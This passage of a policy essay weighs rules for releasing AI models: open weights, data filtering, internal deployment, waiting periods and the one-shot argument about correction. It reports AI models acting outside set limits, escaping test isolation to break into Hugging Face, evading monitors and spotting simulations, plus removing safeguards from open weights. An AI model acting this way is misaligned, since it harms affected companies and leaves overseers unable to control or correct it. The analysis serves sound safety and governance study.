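*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends treating tests of this kind as necessary before publishing weights. It adds that auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal states, because outsiders who can only send the model questions cannot test what an attacker could do by altering it.

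### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If attackers can remove safeguards that a developer adds late in training, the developer might instead make sure that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea. (The lead author is Kyle O'Brien of the research group EleutherAI, not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.)

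"Deep Ignorance" reports training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words connected with dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8 to 9% of the total. A gentler filter sent some of them to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

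To measure the effect, they tested the models on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They first had to repair the standard multiple-choice test, because a model could get 46% of the questions right by picking the longest of the four answers. When they scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models scored no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge.

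They then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, which would probably cost around $100 to rent. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with at least ten thousand times that budget. Good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, because the scientific dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data would be harder to collect.

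The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The models were small and weak for their size. Filtering also appears to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as abusive language.

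OpenAI's experience suggests that partly filtering training data achieves little. It roughly halved the material from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model without that reduction. Hacking skill may be even harder to filter out. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was limited at hacking mostly by its general skill at long tasks, and a developer that wants to sell a good programming model cannot leave that skill out.

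According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), existing off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes a downloader can make. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends research on methods for erasing dangerous knowledge from finished models, but describes these methods as early-stage. For now, a developer should assume that a capable and determined downloader will be able to use all of the model's capabilities.

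### Comparing a release with what is already available

Defenders of open weights reply that only the danger a release adds is relevant. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

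The reply is correct but incomplete, and it fits into the decision model. Let *s* be the share of the harm that would happen anyway through other models. The expected loss that the release adds is then *p* × *L* × (1 − *s*). With a 5% chance of danger and a loss of 100, this added loss is smaller than the benefit of 2 when *s* is above 0.6.

The same correction applies to the benefit. If existing open models would already provide 60% of the useful results, the new model adds a benefit of 0.8 rather than 2, and the release is no better justified than before. People who argue from marginal risk have to explain why the new model adds more good than harm, not only why it adds little harm.

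Judging each release against the latest rival can also let capabilities ratchet upward, as Wallace and colleagues warned in their own paper. The altered gpt-oss was about 4 points ahead of DeepSeek's model on the SecureBio tests. If ten successive releases each went 4 points beyond the last, open models would gain 40 points, even though every developer had truthfully reported a small advance. This resembles the way NASA came to accept damaged O-rings, except that the releases can come from different companies, so no single organisation holds the whole record.

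The baseline moved quickly in the summer of 2026. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, it was probably the most capable open-weight model, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Another Chinese company, Moonshot, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July, and CAISI found that this model did better than GLM-5.2 on a test of building software attacks. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was stronger again. A developer publishing weights in September could therefore have cited a higher baseline than one publishing in early June.

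Comparing models by test scores also leaves out price. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated company network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the same money. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated scores as the only thing that matters, although models may also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain.

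### How far open models trail

A second defence is that the most capable models have generally been closed, so by the time open-weight models catch up, people have already seen the same abilities and had some months to prepare. Estimates of this lag vary with who measures it and how.

*Open-weight models*, a topic page by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, lists an average lag for these models of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI estimated the May 2026 gap at 8 points on its index of overall ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry and Jaeho Lee for the same group, measured only hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

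| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
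| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its own method the lag in hacking had shortened. Barry's later figure comes from a different index, so it does not show that the lag grew again. The most recent measurement of the lag in hacking is therefore 6 to 7 months, and nothing in the table supports a lag of a year or more.

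The private benchmarks probably measure overall ability better, since developers can tune a model to public tests. The newest releases show the same split. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December and compared it with other leading models, including Mistral Large 4 from France and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The scores below are percentages of tasks completed. Amazon wrote the held-out tasks itself and did not train Ergo on them.

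| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (public coding test) | Amazon's held-out coding tasks | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 78.7 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 | 61.2 |
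| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 55.3 | 6.3 |

On the public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model in the table, and Ergo beat all of them except Claude Fable 5.2. These two open models are well behind the current closed ones on Amazon's own tasks and the science test. Both beat GPT-5.5 on all three. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, so open models have passed a leading closed model on these tests about seven months after its release. Amazon has an interest in presenting its held-out tasks as the fair ones, but the open models also trail on the science test, which is public.

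Defenders should plan for the shortest plausible lag. If they prepare for four months and get eight, they lose a little money and effort, whereas preparing for eight months and getting four leaves them exposed.

### What the lead time is worth

The lag helps only if people use it, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing deliberately tried to do. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 then arrived about four months after Claude Mythos Preview, and could also build complete software attacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic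 competes with Z.ai and has good reason to stress this contrast. But the exact numbers matter little, since people who download an open model can remove its safeguards anyway.

Users remain exposed to a software weakness until they receive the fix, even if defenders have already found the weakness and written the repair. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet shipped. The model worked backward from the fixes to the weaknesses and produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A few months of lead time are worth much less to an organisation that takes months to install updates.

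Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. The patch experiment supports Papadatos in cases where installing the patch is the defender's slowest step, because a better model does not speed up installation much.

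Experience with closed models also gives only limited evidence about the effects of releasing weights. If a closed model with strong hacking ability causes little harm for six months, monitoring, filters and bans may be part of the reason, and publishing the weights removes most of those safeguards.

### What publication offers that an API cannot

An organisation that runs a model on its own computers need not send its data to anyone else. It can adapt the model to its own work and pay only for computing. AISI adds that openness makes some safety research possible, including some of its own. For example, EleutherAI published the models trained for *Deep Ignorance* so that others could study the effects of filtering. Companies that might otherwise depend on two or three American suppliers can also now choose among several open models, which increases competition.

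Open weights also protect users from a supplier withdrawing a model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its users could only protest. Nobody can take Ergo away from a company that has downloaded it. This benefit is tied to the danger, because a developer that could recall a harmful model could also recall one that people relied on. A developer could offer much of the protection without releasing the weights, for example by promising to keep each version available for several years, but its users would have to trust the promise.

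These benefits are strongest for models that are useful without being dangerous, which includes most open-weight models so far. They are a reason to keep any rule narrow, but they do not justify giving everyone access to a model that can help novices make biological weapons, because hospitals and universities could get most of the same benefits from a somewhat weaker model.

### Theft and copying

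A developer can also lose control of a model it never meant to publish. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Limiting access to vetted partners works far better for an API, because the developer can cut off a partner who breaks the rules, whereas a single leak of the weights is enough to lose control of them. If each of 100 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

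Unlike a leaker, a government or criminal group that broke into the company's computers and stole the model would probably keep it to itself. Fewer people could then misuse it, but those people would be unusually capable, and the developer might never find out. Theft also makes a rule against release less protective. Suppose a withheld model has a 10% chance of being stolen, and theft would do as much harm as publication. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of danger and a loss of 100, withholding the model still leaves an expected loss of 0.5. The risk of theft begins when training produces a capable model, so a promise to secure the weights has to take effect before anyone discusses a release date.

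People can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique known as distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca by training the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model, all for under $600. Alpaca was good at following simple instructions but far less capable than a frontier model. Copying harder skills presumably takes many more examples, which gives a developer some chance of noticing the traffic and blocking the accounts.

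API access is not completely reversible either, because of distillation. Withdrawing a model does not recover the answers people have already saved, and a model trained on those answers may not inherit the original's safeguards. Distillation also complicates the argument from marginal risk. To the extent that open developers catch up by distilling closed models, each closed release helps create the open model that will later count as already available.

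### When to fix a rule before publishing weights

Most open-weight models do not need a special rule, because even their worst altered versions are far from being able to cause a disaster. A rule is worthwhile when an altered version might come close to that point and the developer would learn something by waiting. In the first section's example of an irreversible release, waiting for a decisive test was worth 0.98 against a benefit of 2, so a delay of a few weeks would lose little by comparison.

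Such a rule should require at least the following:

- **A test of altered versions.** The developer trains the model toward harm, as OpenAI did, and gives outside auditors full access so that they can try to do better.
- **A fixed ceiling.** The developer sets a maximum level of dangerous ability before it sees the results, with a margin for better methods later. Comparisons with rival models can lower that ceiling or inform decisions below it, but they cannot raise it. The baseline for comparison stays the same for a year or more, so that small steps add up in plain sight.
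- **A reversible stage first.** The developer offers the model through an API, or to vetted testers on its own computers, before it publishes the weights.
- **A waiver that the product team cannot grant itself.** NASA let the manager of the booster project waive his own launch constraint six times.

Z.ai followed part of this sequence with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. That was better than publishing at once. But Z.ai had announced at the start that full access would follow in two weeks, so the partners would have had to give a reason to stop the release. It would be sounder to make release depend on results, such as the auditors finishing their tests or software makers releasing fixes for the weaknesses the model had found.

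If a rule makes one company withhold its weights, another developer may publish a similar model within months. NASA did not face this problem, because nobody else would have launched Challenger if NASA had kept it on the ground. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release strong models with open weights. One company's restraint may therefore only delay the risk, and the value of the delay depends on how well defenders use it. A shared rule would achieve more, but existing checks in the US have mostly covered closed models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework, which reviews some closed models for hacking risk, did not yet cover open ones.

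## Use inside the company before public release

Companies use a new frontier model internally well before outsiders can use it, let alone download its weights. Staff ask it to write code and run experiments, and automated systems also send it requests. Some of this work helps build the next model. The consequential moment may therefore come before the company announces anything, when a rule that covers only public releases would not yet apply.

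### The case for looking earlier than release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that companies and testers were wrong to concentrate on public release. Running crash tests on cars and clinical trials on medical devices before sale makes sense, METR reasoned, because the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it, even while it is still private. Thieves might steal the weights, an employee might misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers.

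METR thought the better comparison was with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before anyone has a product. At a minimum, it wanted companies to test models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also recommended better forecasts of what the next model will be able to do, closer monitoring inside the company and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It still considered testing before release probably necessary to guard against misuse by outsiders.

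METR also judged training much harder to reverse than public or internal use. Switching off public access ends the risk from malicious customers, and stopping internal use ends the risk from that use. Stopping a training run helps less, because the trained model still exists and someone can steal it. But this comparison leaves out whatever the model did before the company switched it off, and it can do a lot during internal use.

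### How much companies use their own models

According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document, Claude had written over 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its internal repositories as of May 2026, up from single digits before early 2025. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of productivity. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

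In a leaked letter, the investment firm Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's computing goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites these figures in a passage reproduced in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). They are an investor's guesses and could be well off. Even so, a company that uses its own product this much exposes its code and research to any fault in the model before public release.

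### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the best-documented case. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods, and in May it had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It let a limited group inside the company use the model under monitoring, and the model then behaved in ways that none of OpenAI's existing tests had covered.

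Earlier models had usually stopped and reported back when they ran into a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes it acted outside the limits OpenAI had set. On one task, staff had told it to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it followed the instructions of the public contest it was working on and posted its result online. In another case, each step looked acceptable on its own, but together they led to something nobody would have approved.

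OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, since forgetting them had been part of the problem.
- It built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
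- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The replay is limited evidence because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these failures, so it was testing them on kinds of misbehaviour it already knew about. OpenAI also acknowledges that replays do not always reproduce the original behaviour. The result suggests that the company would catch a repeat of these failures, but it is weaker evidence that the company would catch a new kind, and its earlier tests had missed the original kind.

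The episode still supports OpenAI's main conclusion that testing has to be combined with limited use, monitoring and the ability to pause. Staff, like other vetted users, are a good first group for finding faults in the model itself. OpenAI's pause also suggests a fairly high *d*, the chance in the first section's decision model that a developer notices a danger and acts on it. However, OpenAI chose to publish this case, and outsiders cannot count any that it missed.

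The value of *u*, the share of harm that withdrawal cannot undo, depends on what the model did. OpenAI quickly took down the result that the model had published without permission, but several other participants had already adopted the technique. Six successive record entries credit it, including one from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the technique online during a test. Nobody was hurt, because the technique was only a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. But the takedown did not undo any of the spread, and it would not have done so if the model had published something dangerous.

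OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July, OpenAI models undergoing hacking tests with reduced safeguards escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so rules governing release decisions would not have applied, even though the incident harmed another company.

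Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as concluding that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He was talking about misaligned models, which might do damage during training or internal tests. Limiting public access is still an important barrier to misuse by people. Grok's millions of sexualised images, for example, came from giving X users the feature that made them.

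### The checks OpenAI described in November

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. A detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises them.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
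| Internal deployment | Everyday work by staff, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the model.

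At the research stage, OpenAI uses controls that do not depend on the model behaving well. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI says it is strict at this stage because the model has not finished its safety training, researchers sometimes use far larger set-ups than customers do (10,000 agents at once for the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

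OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, so its actions directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Before this move, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays past sessions from its coding tool, Codex, to see how the model tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor, because a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

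Staff use is then subject to the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as public use will be. By default, staff who use Codex also have an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them for a decision. OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) also reports, and looks especially for data leaving the company. Before a public release, it runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and re-examines the alarms raised during internal use.

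This puts a decision before wide internal use, as METR had asked. The weak point is that, outside the isolated environments, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring, and both have become harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra often appeared to notice when it was in a simulation, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some monitors. A model could therefore look safe in the review and behave differently in later work. In addition, most of the people who decide work for OpenAI, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

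In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a still earlier checkpoint. It called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. For now, OpenAI only aspires to turn this documentation into a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case would put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, as Thiokol's engineers expected on the night before the Challenger launch.

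### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of rule on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models, which Amodei treats as a matter of degree. Companies have used models for years to write code that filters data or to make their chips run more efficiently. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no person involved or able to understand the process. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

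The proposed rule falls between these extremes. A company with a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally.

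Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The wait applies to research aimed at improving later models. Amodei called it an experiment that may get longer. The Straits Times attributed the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it fits Amodei's request for a law that would also bind competitors.

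A waiting period has an advantage over most of the checks above because it requires no judgment on the day it ends. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, and nobody can dismiss a tester's doubts as too vague. Someone still has to decide what counts as "significantly greater capabilities", however, and a company could avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to be significant. Comparing each new model with a fixed reference model, instead of the latest one, would make that harder.

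Two groups have estimated how much time such a rule would gain, both using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Lifland (2026) gives the project's own estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) give the other in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

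| Milestone | Estimate by | Delay from the longer wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | Lifland | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) | About 2 weeks |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | About 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days' wait) | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 126 days (60 days' wait) | 37 days |

The delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose a new model makes research *m* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *W* days, the company does only as much research as the new model would have allowed in *W*/*m* days, so it loses *W* × (1 − 1/*m*) days. If the new model speeds research up by a quarter (*m* = 1.25), the company loses only 12 days in a 60-day wait. If it doubles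 the speed, the company loses 30. A waiting period therefore slows research most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when there is most reason to want a waiting period.

Lifland describes the figures in the table as medians of wide distributions, and generously assumes that the longer rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The 14-day figures depend on the wait staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The two estimates also use the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

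Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not gain that much, and estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and sees some value in the 14-day version as practice.

A wait also gives testers time with a model before it can affect its successor. Whether the wait is long enough for this depends on how long they take to find a fault. One tester of GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. A 14-day wait would have ended long before that, and a 60-day wait at about the same time. The company has to use the time for testing, because a wait in which nobody learns anything only postpones the same decision.

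### Starting the clock at public release

Patel agrees with the waiting period but would start it only when the company releases the model to the public. As AdamYedidia summarises the reasoning, public release is risky because users may get past the safeguards and do harm, but using the model to build more powerful models is riskier. On this view, a company should release the model first, and if it isn't confident enough to do that, it shouldn't let the model work on its successor.

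The amendment also addresses companies' incentive to withhold their best models. Patel expects public releases to cause companies more trouble as each new model threatens more jobs and prompts governments to react, whereas internal research attracts no such attention. Serving customers will also matter less to a company that expects far more revenue from reaching superintelligence first. The gap between the models that companies use and the ones they sell would then grow by default. Under Patel's rule, a company that kept its best model to itself could not use it for research, so secrecy would slow the company down.

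Patel also thinks that a public period without trouble would be good evidence that the model is safe to use in developing its successor. AdamYedidia, who found the essay convincing overall, doubts this, and seems right to. Members of the public cannot give a model access to its developer's code and training systems, so their use reveals little about how it behaves with that access. A billion conversations without trouble would show that trouble is very rare in ordinary conversations, but they would hardly limit the chance that the model misbehaves when it can influence its successor.

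Public use is also not the smaller risk for every model. A model that could help novices make biological weapons may be more dangerous when millions of strangers can use it than when it stays in a closely monitored laboratory. Patel's rule would give its developer a reason to release it quickly, because each week of caution would delay the start of the clock. The pressure to launch would then return at the one step where the public is exposed.

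Patel's rule is hard to apply to Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never opened that model to everyone and instead released Claude Fable 5, a relative with safeguards. The rule would have to specify whether releasing a restricted relative starts the public period for the unrestricted model. If it does, the public period tests the safeguards as much as the model. If it doesn't, Anthropic couldn't use Mythos Preview to build anything without first releasing it to everyone.

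A compromise might keep the sound part of Patel's argument, that outsiders should see the model before the company uses it to build another. These outsiders could be independent testers, who would have more access than the public and less opportunity to cause harm.

### How far internal use resembles a launch

Internal use has no single moment of commitment like a rocket's ignition. A company can give a model to a few staff, add more over time, and withdraw access if needed. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, made changes and then started again. In these respects, internal use is closer to a staged release than to the Challenger launch.

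Internal use has no public date, unlike a rocket launch or a public release. This removes some of the usual sources of go fever, since no customer is waiting and no launch event is scheduled. But it also means there may be no identifiable decision. A researcher might try the model on a small problem, colleagues ask for access, and after some weeks it is the default tool for writing code. By contrast, Thiokol's engineers knew that the Challenger launch was planned for the next morning and whom to call. A required review or waiting period sets a date for internal use, so people with doubts know when to raise them.

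Internal use also means that only employees can see a fault, and many of them benefit from the speed the model gives them. After public release, users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and researchers with no connection to xAI counted Grok's images. If each user has an independent 1% chance of noticing and reporting a subtle fault, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of catching it, and a group of 1,000 would almost certainly catch it. Keeping the group small limits the harm but makes discovery less likely, unless automated monitoring makes up the difference.

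Companies have begun to let a few outside testers work inside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining being a malicious Claude and trying to work out how to get away with running a rogue AI there. These arrangements put a few more people in a position to object, but they are voluntary and the company can decline to renew them.

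A company can withdraw access to a model more easily than it can undo the work the model has already done. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes to its code each day and the new model writes 80% of them (only the 80% is based on Anthropic's experience). If staff discover after 14 days that the model has been introducing a subtle fault, they have 11,200 changes to check. Software records make this possible, though laborious. If the company has meanwhile used some of that code to train the next model, it may have to discard that model too. The waiting period delays this kind of use, which is the hardest to reverse, and a company that notices the fault in time loses some work and perhaps a training run. This assumes the company still controls both models when it finds the fault, and people who warn that there may be no second attempt are questioning that assumption.

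## Whether one system must be right the first time

People can pause a preview, roll back an update or discard a training run only if they can still act on the model after something goes wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, expects that an AI system will at some point be able to stop people from doing so. If so, a long series of reversible releases only postpones a one-shot decision.

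### The first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time people run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. One of his examples is an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first, but says a bad enough error would leave nobody to learn from it. He doesn't think the problem is insoluble, and says that with unlimited retries researchers would work out in a hundred years which ideas held up.

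In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a wider audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI with space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair by hand after launch. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) describes two probes that NASA lost.

NASA designed the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could repair it with software updates sent by radio. In November 1982, when the lander had been on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

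Mars Observer went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce those eleven months on Earth.

The Viking case is more useful for thinking about AI releases. A developer's ability to withdraw a model depends on monitoring software, access controls and staff who believe what the monitors show. A fault that damages any of these is therefore harder to fix.

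The argument has three premises:

1. Some AI system, or group of systems, will be able to prevent people from correcting it.
2. Conditions before that point differ from conditions after it in ways that affect how the system behaves.
3. A method that kept weaker systems safe may fail on a stronger one.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the change in conditions. Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you test him by making him mock dictator of your town. He may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so you learn little from the test about what he would do with an army.

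A developer could test a weaker AI by trying to fool it into believing that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI dim enough to be fooled, while the AI that matters would see real options for taking over and understand them in detail.

Yudkowsky's example of a problem that stays hidden at lower levels of capability is an AI that changes its behaviour to look safer than it is. If a system is too weak to deceive its overseers, they cannot find out whether it would.

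In the first section's decision model, a system that can prevent its own correction reduces *d*, the chance of catching and stopping the danger, to about zero and makes *L*, the loss, as large as it can be.

### The argument from many small steps

OpenAI had a similar fear but drew the opposite conclusion. In 2023 it wrote that it wanted to learn by deploying less powerful systems, to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios". It expected people and institutions to adapt while the stakes were low. It added that if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted, it would significantly change its plans.

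OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) contrasts a discontinuous world, where AI transforms everything in one leap, with a continuous one, where developers learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one. OpenAI had come to believe in the continuous world and criticised its own earlier caution over GPT-2, but it conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

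The contrast doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's argument, because a gradual process can still pass a point of no return. His example is the fall of France in 1940. German troops crossed the border one battalion after another, and France could have lost many small fights and recovered. But it had no time to rebuild the Maginot Line, its border fortifications, after seeing where the attack came, and it could not lose the war and try again.

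In his newsletter post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts OpenAI's method of step-by-step release for now but doubts that progress is smooth enough to rely on. He lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the releases that felt like jumps. He expects safety methods to stop working at about the time failures become more dangerous, because greater capability causes both. He concludes that releasing step by step is a good policy only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

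### What the critics accept and reject

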